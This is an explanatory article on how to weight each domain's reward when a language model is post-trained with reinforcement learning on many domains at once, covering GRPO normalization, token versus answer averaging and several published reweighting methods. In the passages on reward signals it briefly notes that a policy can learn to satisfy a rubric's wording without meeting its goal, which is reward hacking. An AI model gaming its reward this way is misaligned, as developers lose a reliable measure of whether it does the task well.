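# How much weight each domain's reward should get in multi-domain post-training

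## Training one model on many domains

Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as a set of techniques that make the pretrained model more useful for later tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

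A developer might want one model to handle mathematics, medical advice and ethical dilemmas. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For medical advice, a second language model grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For ethical dilemmas, another language model scores how well the answer weighs the considerations. The mathematics checker makes few mistakes, but it may return only zeros on hard problems. The medical judge may pass an answer on one reading and fail it on the next. The ethics judge has to score dilemmas that allow several defensible answers. Because all of these scores are used to update the same model, the developer has to decide, deliberately or by default, how much each domain should count.

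Decisions about post-training matter more as its share of computing grows. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but trained the open Nemotron 3 family on all of them simultaneously. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that a unified mixture helps prevent the model from getting worse at one task while it improves at others. That model still learned from human preferences in a separate, later stage. By October, the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) learned from human preferences in the same stage as the other tasks, with each answer routed to the checker or reward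 model for its task. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) notes that as the number of training environments grows, each domain supplies only a small part of any batch, which dilutes its signal and makes the domains harder to balance. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models and then taught their skills to a single student model. The weighting problem remains at this later stage, because the formula for teaching the student contains a weight for every domain.

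### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training, the policy, and calls the score an answer earns its reward. An automatic checker can supply the reward wherever a task has a known right answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use the simplest rule, which pays 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Code can work the same way. For one set of programming problems in Nemotron 3.5, a machine compiles the model's program, runs it against tests and pays 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. ("Automatic" is sometimes a generous word. When NVIDIA trained a specialist in reasoning for the same model, it used a language model to verify the answers in mathematics and science.)

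Medical advice has no single right answer to match, so a judge applies a rubric. For HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave them positive weights for things a good answer does and negative weights for things it should avoid. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, train models on these conversations using the benchmark's own scoring rule, which adds up the weights of all the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rubric gives 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication, and −4 for naming a dose without asking about current medication. An answer that urges emergency care and names a dose without asking earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

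*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses expert-written criteria for ethical dilemmas, taken from the MoReBench benchmark, but combines them differently. The score is the share of positive points the answer earned minus the share of negative points it incurred. Under that rule, the verdicts in the medical example would give 5/8 − 4/4 = −0.375. The same judgments therefore produce a mildly good score in one domain and a bad one in the other, only because the points are combined differently.

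Reward signals can differ quite a lot in quality even within one domain. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the verdicts of GPT-5, the benchmark's usual judge, because GPT-5 was too expensive to call for every training answer. The small model's agreement with GPT-5 was 87.07% on everyday dilemmas but 69.21% on questions that call for reasoning within a particular philosophical framework, such as utilitarianism.

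A learned model of human preferences is the remaining kind of reward. People compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons until it can put a number on answers nobody has rated. Lambert traces the standard version to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It suits qualities such as conversational tone, where people recognise a better answer more easily than they can write down criteria for one. The three example domains do without it:

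| Domain | What scores an answer | Possible scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | A program that compares the final answer with a known one | 0 or 1 |
| Medical advice | A judge that applies a rubric by physicians | At most 1, and below 0 if faults outweigh merits |
| Ethical dilemmas | A small judge that imitates a larger one and applies an expert rubric | −1 to 1 |

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

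Most of the work above uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn scores into changes in the model's parameters. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict an answer's expected score. GRPO drops that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average score as the baseline.

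Here is the calculation for one mathematics problem and a group of four answers, with invented scores.

1. Sample: the policy writes four answers to the problem.
2. Score: the checker accepts the first and rejects the rest, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. Subtract the group mean: the mean is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others.
4. Divide by the group standard deviation: this is about 0.433, so the results are about 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. These numbers are the advantages.
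5. Update: the algorithm changes the parameters so that the first answer becomes more likely and the other three less likely.

The last step follows a general pattern described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*. Each answer has a direction in parameter space that makes it more likely, and the update multiplies that direction by a number for how good the answer was. In GRPO this number is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much one step can gain from changing a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Real groups are larger than four. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, and Nemotron 3.5 samples 16.

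Because the baseline comes from the group itself, only differences within the group matter. A group of four correct answers and a group of four wrong ones both have no effect, since every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if a reward function gives nearly every answer in a group the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, even if most of the answers were wrong. The division in step 4 puts groups with wide and narrow spreads of scores on one scale, which also changes how much each domain counts.

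### One objective for several domains

With several domains, the training goal becomes a weighted sum. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write it in a general form that, for the three example domains, comes to

J(θ) = α₁ E[R₁] + α₂ E[R₂] + α₃ E[R₃]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the scoring rules for mathematics, medical advice and ethical dilemmas. E[R₁] is the expected reward in mathematics, which is the model's average score over all the mathematics prompts and all the answers it might write to them. The α's are positive and add up to 1. In this version they are sampling weights, so α₁ is the fraction of training prompts that come from mathematics.

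Each training step draws a batch of prompts from several domains and scores each answer with its own domain's scorer. It computes advantages within each prompt's group of answers, so it never compares a mathematics answer with a medical one. The domains interact only when their contributions are added into one update, where the weights determine which has more influence.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for mathematics and 0.2 each for medicine and a third domain. A change to the model that raises the expected mathematics reward by 0.1 and lowers the medical one by 0.2 still raises the objective by 0.02 (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Yu and colleagues report that joint training often produces such trades. Whether this one is acceptable depends on how much the developers care about each domain, which is its value weight, and on whether a 0.2 drop in the medical reward corresponds to worse advice. The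 formula doesn't account for how well the reward tracks the quality of the advice, because it takes each R as given.

### How a reward signal can be poor

A reward signal is sparse when few answers succeed. If a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 independent answers will contain no success about 85% of the time (0.99 to the power of 16), and such a group produces no update. Yang and colleagues point out that the signal also vanishes when the model already solves everything. In the literature, "sparse" can also mean that a reward arrives only once, at the end of a long answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses the word in roughly that way when it contrasts ordinary rewards with feedback on every token. The first meaning is the relevant one for weighting domains, because the rarity of success determines how many groups teach the model anything.

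A signal is noisy when scoring the same answer repeatedly gives different scores. If a judge scores four equally good pieces of medical advice on a criterion so vague that its verdict is close to a coin toss, it might well return 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then computes the same advantages as in the mathematics example, 1.73 and −0.58, and pushes the model toward the first answer just as hard, even though that answer is no better than the others.

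This is a common problem. *RAR^2* (2026), a study from Tencent and several universities, had a judge score each answer repeatedly on the same criteria and measured how often the verdicts held. While a small model trained on HealthBench, criteria with inconsistent verdicts made up more than 40% of the learning signal. The share was lower on a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, so the figure describes one judge on one set of rubrics and is no constant of medical training. (The study's own word for these criteria is "unstable", but the defect is noise in the sense used here: nothing has changed between one scoring and the next.)

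A signal is unstable if its scoring or meaning shifts during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a form of this called semantic drift, in which a criterion's meaning changes while its text stays the same. One cause is that the model's answers change, since "factual accuracy" is a different test for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong. The policy may also learn to satisfy a criterion's wording without doing what it was meant to reward, or the developers may retrain the judge during training. Shan and Shao present semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature, and nobody has yet validated the measure they propose for it.

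*DeepSeekMath* already warned that a reward model may stop being good enough as the policy changes, and explored retraining it on new answers mixed with 10% old data. *PromptOps* (2026) describes the same problem in deployed systems, where a fixed judge can lose its agreement with human standards simply because the cases it evaluates change. In reinforcement learning, each policy update changes those cases.

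A judge's rewards do not always drift from the truth during training, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge designed to give well-calibrated probabilities, using an answer key to check the 25,600 answers in each training run. The gap between the judge's rewards and the truth stayed flat as the policy changed. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. That result comes from questions with an answer key, which ethical dilemmas do not have.

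A fourth defect is consistent error. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time looks dependable, but the policy learns to pass the rubric instead of meeting the goal behind it, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

The argument for giving less weight to a domain with a noisy reward is that training uses only a handful of answers per prompt, and in a sample that small, random errors can outweigh the real differences between answers. The objective itself gives no reason to discount noise, because if a judge's errors are random and average out to zero, they don't change the expected reward E[R₂]. The domains with the noisiest rewards may also be the ones developers care about most, and a model that gets almost no training in medical advice will not become good at it. Where successes are rare, a developer could reasonably sample more answers, which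 would give the domain a larger share of the compute.

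## Where a domain's weight acts in a training step

Suppose a developer wants medical advice to count twice as much as ethical dilemmas. They can apply that factor of two by drawing more medical prompts, sampling more answers to each prompt, multiplying the medical rewards, multiplying the medical advantages or losses, or changing how much each token counts. These methods have different effects, and multiplying the rewards has no effect under GRPO.

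### Drawing more prompts or more answers

Doubling medicine's share of the prompts relative to ethics also doubles its relative expected contribution to the update. The extra prompts add new information because each has its own group of answers. Multiplying the medical loss by two gives the same expected contribution from fewer prompts, but also doubles their random errors. If errors on different prompts are independent, drawing twice as many prompts doubles the variance of the domain's contribution, while a multiplier of two quadruples it. This is a good reason to apply the weight through sampling when a domain has a noisy judge, provided the developer has the budget for the extra answers.

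The supply of prompts limits how large a share of training a domain can usefully take. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter model from ServiceNow that learned five domains together. Mathematics had a target of 40% of the answers and about 129,000 problems to draw on. Function calling, in which the model writes a correct call to an external program, had a target of 10% and only about 4,000 tasks. The chosen version of the model had trained on 683,000 answers, eight per prompt, which works out to a little over two passes through the function-calling tasks and just over a quarter of a pass through the mathematics problems. A larger share for function calling would mostly have repeated the same tasks.

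Sampling more answers per prompt works differently. Standard GRPO averages over the group, so going from 8 answers to 16 does not by itself double a prompt's weight. It does make the group more likely to contain both successes and failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, if k of G answers are correct, the update from that prompt is

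σ × (mean direction of the correct answers − mean direction of the incorrect ones), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

An answer's direction is the direction that makes that answer more likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. σ is largest, at 0.5, when the rewards are evenly split, and zero when they are all the same.

For a prompt the model solves half the time, 11 answers give on average 95% of the update that a very large group would give. A prompt it solves 5% of the time needs 69 answers to reach the same level and gets only 54% with the common group size of 8. Going from 8 answers to 69 therefore raises the hard prompt's expected update by a factor of about 1.8, but takes more than eight times as much compute to generate the answers, which makes it an inefficient way to add weight. A larger group does, however, make it more likely that at least one answer succeeds, and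 a group without a success contributes zero whatever the multiplier.

(Some implementations average over all the answers or tokens in a batch instead of group by group. In those, extra answers do bring extra weight.)

### Why multiplying the reward does nothing

The most obvious place to apply a weight is the reward itself, but the weight cancels out when advantages are normalized within each group. In the mathematics group from the earlier example, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. Multiplying the rewards by 0.2 gives 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, which lowers the mean to 0.05 and the standard deviation to about 0.0866. The successful answer's advantage is then 0.15/0.0866, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.05/0.0866, or about −0.58, the same as before.

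The same thing happens with any positive constant c, because c multiplies every term:

(c·r − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is an answer's reward and μ is the group mean. If a developer distrusts the ethics judge and multiplies its rewards by 0.2, the factor cancels and has no effect. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Balanced Aggregation*, so the cancellation would fail for rewards small enough to be comparable with that constant.

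A constant also cancels only when it applies to the whole reward. If a score adds a bonus for brevity to a mark for correctness, changing the size of the bonus changes the answers' relative scores, and so changes the advantages. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called MO-GRPO that standardizes each part separately before adding the results, so a constant on any single part cancels too.

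Another variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward multiplier works as expected. Multiplying rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 by 0.2 reduces the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.15 and −0.05. However, unintended differences in reward scale also change the advantages, such as those that arise because HealthBench and MoReBench turn the same verdicts into scores differently.

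Dropping the division also changes how much a prompt's difficulty affects its weight, which goes from σ to σ² in Bay and Yearick's formula. If the directions are equally large, a prompt the model solves once in 16 attempts moves the model 48% as much as one it solves eight times in 16 under GRPO, but only 23% as much under Dr. GRPO. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the update going to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. A developer who removes the division to make reward multipliers work will therefore also reduce the influence of domains where success is rare.

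### How small differences become large advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels a deliberate weight, also inflates accidental differences. Suppose a judge scores four equally good pieces of medical advice at 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, with the extra 0.02 due to chance. The mean is 0.605, the standard deviation is about 0.0087, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO's squared advantages average 1 in any group whose scores differ, however slightly, so the advantages don't show that these four answers were practically tied.

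Dr. GRPO would give them advantages of 0.015 and −0.005, one-fiftieth the size of those for a real success among three failures. This helps only when the noise is small, because under either method, random verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 0 get the same advantages as a real success among three failures.

*EFRame* (2025) describes a similar problem in rewards that combine correctness with minor signals such as length or format. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same correctness reward, so the minor signals alone determine the advantages. The model may then learn to prefer a wrong answer because it is shorter. To avoid this, *EFRame* uses all-or-nothing rewards wherever possible. A developer could also reduce a medical rubric to pass or fail, but the model would get no credit for meeting most of the criteria.

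I'd expect this to favour judged domains over checked ones.

When a group of mathematics answers has no real differences, the answers get identical scores and the group contributes nothing to the update. A judge's finely graded scores rarely tie, so almost every group in a judged domain produces full-sized advantages, even when the score differences are meaningless.

### Multiplying the advantage or the loss

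Under GRPO, then, the domain weight has to multiply the advantages after normalization. A weight of 0.2 changes advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 to 0.35 and −0.12, which reduces the domain's influence to a fifth.

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying an advantage by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying the clipped loss by it. The two differ only when the loss also contains the drift penalty. Multiplying a domain's whole loss by 0.2 weakens both the reward signal and the penalty, while multiplying only the advantages by 0.2 weakens just the reward signal, so the penalty holds the model closer to its earlier behaviour in that domain.

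Some methods already weight advantages for other purposes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adjusts the weights during training to correct an error that depends on how hard a prompt is for the current model.

### Why equal weights rarely stay equal

A domain's nominal weight is the number a developer sets. Its effective weight is its share of the update, which can differ greatly from the nominal weight.

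One cause is the unanimous groups, which Bay and Yearick call silent. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this probability is 66% at a success rate of 5% and less than 1% at a success rate of 50%. Across Big-Math, it is 44%.

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, a set of tasks in which the model infers a rule from examples. ARC had a much higher rate of silent groups than Zebra, so it supplied less of the useful training data than its nominal weight implied. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and draws replacements. This keeps the batch full, but in mixed training it gives domains with fewer silent groups a larger share of the batch.

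The sampler that Ramesh and colleagues built sets a quota of informative prompts for each domain. To compensate for prompts that will be filtered out, it multiplies a domain's sampling weight by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a cap, where ρ is the fraction of the domain's recent groups that were silent, meaning that every answer in the group received the same reward. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of ARC groups and 20% of Zebra groups are silent, and the two domains should count equally. The factors are 2.5 and 1.25, so the sampler draws two ARC prompts for every Zebra prompt, and both domains supply the same number after filtering. If a domain still falls short, the sampler keeps drawing until it fills the quota or exhausts its budget. Generating the discarded answers still uses compute, and the filter doesn't remove groups whose rewards differ only because of judge noise.

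Answer length is another cause. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. The alternative is to average over all tokens at once. For a group of G answers, where answer i has Tᵢ tokens and φᵢₜ is the loss term for its token t, the two rules are

by answer: (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ φᵢₜ

by token: (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ φᵢₜ, with N = Σᵢ Tᵢ

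Zeng and colleagues studied how averaging by token or by answer affects training within a single prompt's group of answers. Averaging by token gives more influence to the right or wrong answers, whichever are longer. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the push away from them outweighs the push toward the right ones. Averaging by answer avoids this but reduces the influence of each token in a long answer. In their tests on mathematics data, averaging by token reached a higher peak accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging by answer finished training ahead with Qwen3-1.7B. The training framework verl averages by token by default, so a developer may well be using that rule without having deliberately chosen it.

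When the average is taken over a whole mixed batch, the choice between averaging by token and by answer also determines how much each domain counts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mathematics and medicine have equal nominal weights and each supply half the answers. Mathematics answers are 6,000 tokens long and 60% of their groups are silent, while medical answers are 1,000 tokens long and none of their groups are silent. Mathematics then has 2,400 useful tokens for every 1,000 medical ones, so it makes up 71% of the total when averaging by token. It has only 0.4 useful answers for every medical one, so it makes up 29% when averaging by answer.

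### Correcting for long answers

Su and colleagues correct directly for each domain's share of the tokens. Their model is a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one. They first trained a specialist judge for each of mathematics, code and safety, and then trained one student model to match the specialists' token probabilities on judgments the student wrote. Every batch held equal numbers of prompts from the three domains, but mathematics still accounted for 63.28% of the tokens.

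Their fix, called domain contribution reweighting, multiplies every advantage in domain d by

κ_d = α_d / β_d

where α_d is the share the developer wants for the domain and β_d is its observed share of the tokens. With a target of one third each, the reported token shares give these multipliers:

| Domain | Target share | Share of tokens | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 33.3% | 63.28% | 0.53 |
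| Code | 33.3% | 21.96% | 1.52 |
| Safety | 33.3% | 14.76% | 2.26 |

For mathematics, 0.6328 × 0.53 is about a third, as intended. The multipliers average 1 over all the tokens, so the total loss keeps its scale. The formula equalizes the coefficient on each domain's average loss, but domains can still move the model by different amounts if their gradients differ in size.

The training code recalculates the multipliers for every micro-batch, the portion of a batch it processes at one time, and rescales the targets to the domains present. A micro-batch that contains only mathematics therefore gets a multiplier of 1. Because the correction works only where domains share a micro-batch, the full update can still be weighted toward the domain with the longest answers.

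Without the reweighting, average accuracy fell by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, and barely changed on mathematics. The code result is weaker than it looks because much of the drop came from one benchmark with 73 questions, where a fall of 9.59 points amounts to seven questions. Accuracy did not fall on the largest code benchmark, which has 8,866 questions. On safety, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. Su and colleagues ran this comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model and computed advantages from the specialists' probabilities, without GRPO's group normalization. The same arithmetic applies to GRPO, but reweighting might not improve accuracy there.

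### Correcting for fast domains

Differences in grading speed can also distort the mixture. Many systems generate answers and update the model at the same time, and a coding answer that must be run against tests takes longer to grade than a logic answer that needs a quick check. Domains with faster grading can then supply more than their share of the training data.

Apriel-Reasoner's sampler corrects for this by comparing each domain's target share w_d with its share of all answers finished so far, n_d/N:

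a_d = w_d / (n_d/N), limited to the range 0.1 to 10

p_d = w_d·a_d / Σⱼ wⱼ·aⱼ

The next prompt comes from domain d with probability p_d. The sampler uses the plain target shares until 50 answers have finished. The limits on a_d prevent extreme corrections.

In the first logged window of training, function calling made up 20.5% of finished answers against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles made up 5.7% against a target of 15%. Those figures give a_d = 0.49 for function calling and 2.63 for logic. If the other three domains, which together made up 73.8% against a target of 75%, were all off by the same proportion, the sampler would draw function calling about 4% of the time and logic about 33%. These rates are deliberately set past the targets, below 10% for function calling and above 15% for logic, so that the running totals catch up. By the chosen checkpoint, the domains' shares were on average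 0.027 percentage points from their targets.

Counting answers suits this model because its training algorithm, GSPO (a relative of GRPO), averages over answers rather than tokens. But the count includes silent groups, which are removed afterward, so a hard domain can meet its target for finished answers and still have too few useful ones. Pardinas and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a fixed sampler, so it is unclear how much the correction was needed. Some of the early imbalance would probably have faded without it, because under fixed sampling most slow answers do eventually arrive.

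### Why only relative weights matter

The optimizer, which turns the combined gradient into a change in the parameters, adds one more division. Su and colleagues use a version of Adam, a common choice. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every domain's loss becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 therefore train nearly the same model as weights of 6, 2 and 2.

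This depends on all the domains sharing one optimizer. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns that if each task has its own Adam optimizer, scaling the tasks' gradients is ineffective, because each optimizer divides out its own task's scale. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a small experiment that multiplied one task's loss by 10 and the other's by 0.01. A shared optimizer cancels only the overall scale, so the ratios between domains stay the same.

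The overall scale of the weights also matters if the loss contains a term they don't multiply. If a developer multiplies every domain's advantages by ten but leaves the drift penalty unchanged, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the rewards, and the model can move further from its earlier copy. Keeping the average multiplier at 1, as domain contribution reweighting does, avoids changing that balance by accident.

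## How domain weights are set today and how domains affect one another

Only the ratios between domain weights matter, so developers have just a handful of numbers to choose. They can find these ratios by trial, or calculate them from how common and difficult the prompts are or from how training on one domain affects the others. None of the rules below includes a measure of how accurate a domain's reward is.

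### Ratios chosen by trial

Pardinas and colleagues trained Apriel-Reasoner on several mixtures and kept the one that did best on held-out problems from the five training sources. It gave 40% to mathematics, 25% to code, 15% to logic puzzles and 10% each to instruction following and function calling. They compared it with an equal split and with a mixture of only mathematics and code, using four outside benchmarks:

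| Mixture | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by trial | 78.3 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 70.8 |
| Equal split | 75.0 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 70.5 |
| Mathematics and code only | 75.7 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 67.2 |

The chosen mixture came first on all four, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 to 5.5 points on AIME. The clearest result is that dropping the other three domains lowered the code score by 3.6 points, even though it doubled code's share of training. Some of the model's coding skill therefore seems to come from the other domains.

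Trial and error also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate mixture needs its own training run. The final run took about 36 hours on 64 GPUs.

Developers rarely publish their mixtures. Pardinas and colleagues note that even those who release a model's parameters often leave out the full mixture and the details of how they balanced the domains. They published their own mixture, but not the trained model. NVIDIA is a partial exception, since its technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano gave data proportions that *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of multi-domain training, could follow. *To Mix or To Merge* also notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained on all domains jointly, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialists and combined them. According to the study, none of these developers published a detailed comparison of the two approaches.

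A published mixture also gives only the nominal weights. To work out the effective weights, an outsider would need each domain's answer lengths and rate of silent groups.

### Weights from frequency and difficulty

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, calculate the weights from the data. Their method, DISCO, multiplies every reward by two factors:

domain weight = log(1 + 1/p_d)

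difficulty weight = 1/(s + ε)

Here p_d is the domain's share of the prompts, s is the average reward in the group of answers, and ε is a small constant. DISCO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would cancel any multiplier on the reward.

In the experiments, one domain supplied 75% of the prompts and three others about 8.3% each, which gives weights of 0.85 for the large domain and 2.57 for each small one. If the prompts are otherwise alike, these weights lower the large domain's share of the update from 75% to about 50%. Zhou and colleagues also tried 1/p_d, which would equalize the domains' shares, but the logarithm gave a better average on all three models they compared.

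The difficulty weight favours prompts the model rarely solves. For right-or-wrong rewards, it makes a group's influence proportional to 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the group's answers that succeed, as long as at least one does. A group with one success in four therefore counts three times as much as a group with three in four (0.75 against 0.25), whereas GRPO and Dr. GRPO give both the same influence.

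The training set had 4,000 prompts covering film review classification, mathematics, factual questions and multi-step reasoning questions, and every reward was based on an exact match with a known answer. DISCO's average accuracy was 0.3 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's on five of six models and 0.06 points lower on the sixth. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and used 2.7 billion at a time, while the others had at most 1.5 billion.

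The domain weight alone contributed little of this. When Zhou and colleagues used it without the difficulty weight, average accuracy changed by −0.26, +0.02 and +0.69 points on three models. There may have been little imbalance to correct. With plain GRPO on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, raising a domain from 25% to 75% of the prompts improved scores on that domain's benchmarks by only 0.6 to 1.7 points and lowered the average over all benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

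### Weights from transfer

Another reason to give a domain more weight is that training on it can improve the model in other domains. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 prompts about tables, its accuracy at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs rose by 14.6 points. Training on the same number of mathematics prompts raised it by 5.0 points.

Their method, the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, estimates such effects during training. Each step uses prompts from a single domain and then updates that domain's score:

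score = 0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability

Learnability is the domain's average absolute advantage relative to recent values. To measure transferability, the curriculum keeps a running average of each domain's gradient direction and calculates its cosine with every other domain's. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The curriculum averages these cosines for each domain and rescales the averages so that the domain that transfers worst gets about 0 and the best about 1.

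The reason for comparing gradients is a standard approximation. If the model takes a small step of size η on domain d, the loss in domain j changes by about

−η (g_d · g_j)

where g_d and g_j are the two gradients. When their dot product is positive, a step on d also reduces the loss in j.

The sampler then draws domains with higher scores more often, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited. At the published settings, it draws the domain that transfers best about 2.6 times as often as the one that transfers worst, if the two are equally learnable and have been visited equally often.

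Yang and colleagues tested this on six domains with checkable answers. With their curriculum, average accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B was 33.9%, against 31.8% with random sampling and 32.1% with a curriculum that used learnability alone. On Llama3.2-3B, the figures were 31.3%, 29.2% and 28.5%. Mathematics and code transferred worst, so the curriculum sampled them less than random sampling would. Scores on mathematics and code benchmarks were still higher in seven of eight comparisons, though some differences were small.

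Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, give a reason to doubt gradient alignment as a guide. They updated a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then on chat, and measured how much the second update harmed its performance on mathematics. The alignment of the two domains' gradients correlated only weakly with the harm (−0.19). A measure of how far the chat update reversed the mathematics update's changes to token probabilities correlated more strongly (0.40), although its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69. This suggests that a single gradient comparison is unreliable, but it doesn't refute the curriculum, which averages gradients over many steps.

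### A different focus at each step

Lin and colleagues therefore try to stop one step from undoing the last. Their method, OSOL, gives one domain the focus at each training step, according to a schedule, and multiplies the advantages in domain d by

c_d = w_d / Z

where w_d is larger for the focus domain than for the others, and Z is the average of w over all the tokens in the batch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 2 for the focus domain and 1 for the rest, and that the focus domain supplies a quarter of the tokens. Z is then 1.25, and the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.8.

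OSOL also slightly lowers the advantage of each token in the focus domain's answers that the previous step made less likely. This discourages the current step from making those tokens more likely again. The spread of these corrections is 3% of the spread of the advantages.

The tests used equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, OSOL averaged 48.2 out of 100 over the four domains, compared with 43.0 for GRPO and 45.6 for the best competing method. Instruction following ended slightly below its level before training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, OSOL averaged 37.4 and GRPO 35.1, but adding a small drift penalty to GRPO raised its average to 37.0.

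On the smaller model, focus weighting without the token corrections scored 36.0. Token corrections with equal domain weights scored 18.2, below the 22.4 from before training. This indicates that the corrections do harm without focus weighting. It isn't evidence against equal weights in general, since plain GRPO also weights the domains equally.

### Weights on parts of an update

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a model on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. It weights parts of each update according to whether they conflict with what the model learned earlier, rather than weighting whole domains.

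After each stage, the method extracts the main directions in which the parameters changed during that stage. In later stages, it splits every update into components along those directions and a remainder. It multiplies a component by 1.2 if it continues an earlier change and by 0.2 if it reverses one, and leaves the remainder unchanged.

On Qwen3-4B, the full method, which combines the weighting with a new judge for chat, averaged 50.7 over eight benchmarks. The same training stages without either averaged 48.3, and training on all three domains at once averaged 47.8. Adding only the weighting to the stages gave 49.5 and adding only the judge gave 49.4, so each accounts for about half of the gain. Zhang, Wu and Lu report a single training seed, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

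### What these rules do with a noisy reward

CARE-RL addresses reward quality through its judge, which first decides whether a prompt suits a rubric or an overall assessment, then writes the criteria and scores every answer to that prompt against them. On three tests of judging, it agreed with the reference verdicts 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 68% to 74% for a judge that always used a rubric. But the factors of 1.2 and 0.2 don't depend on the judge's accuracy, so CARE-RL would treat an update from a poor judge the same as one from a good judge.

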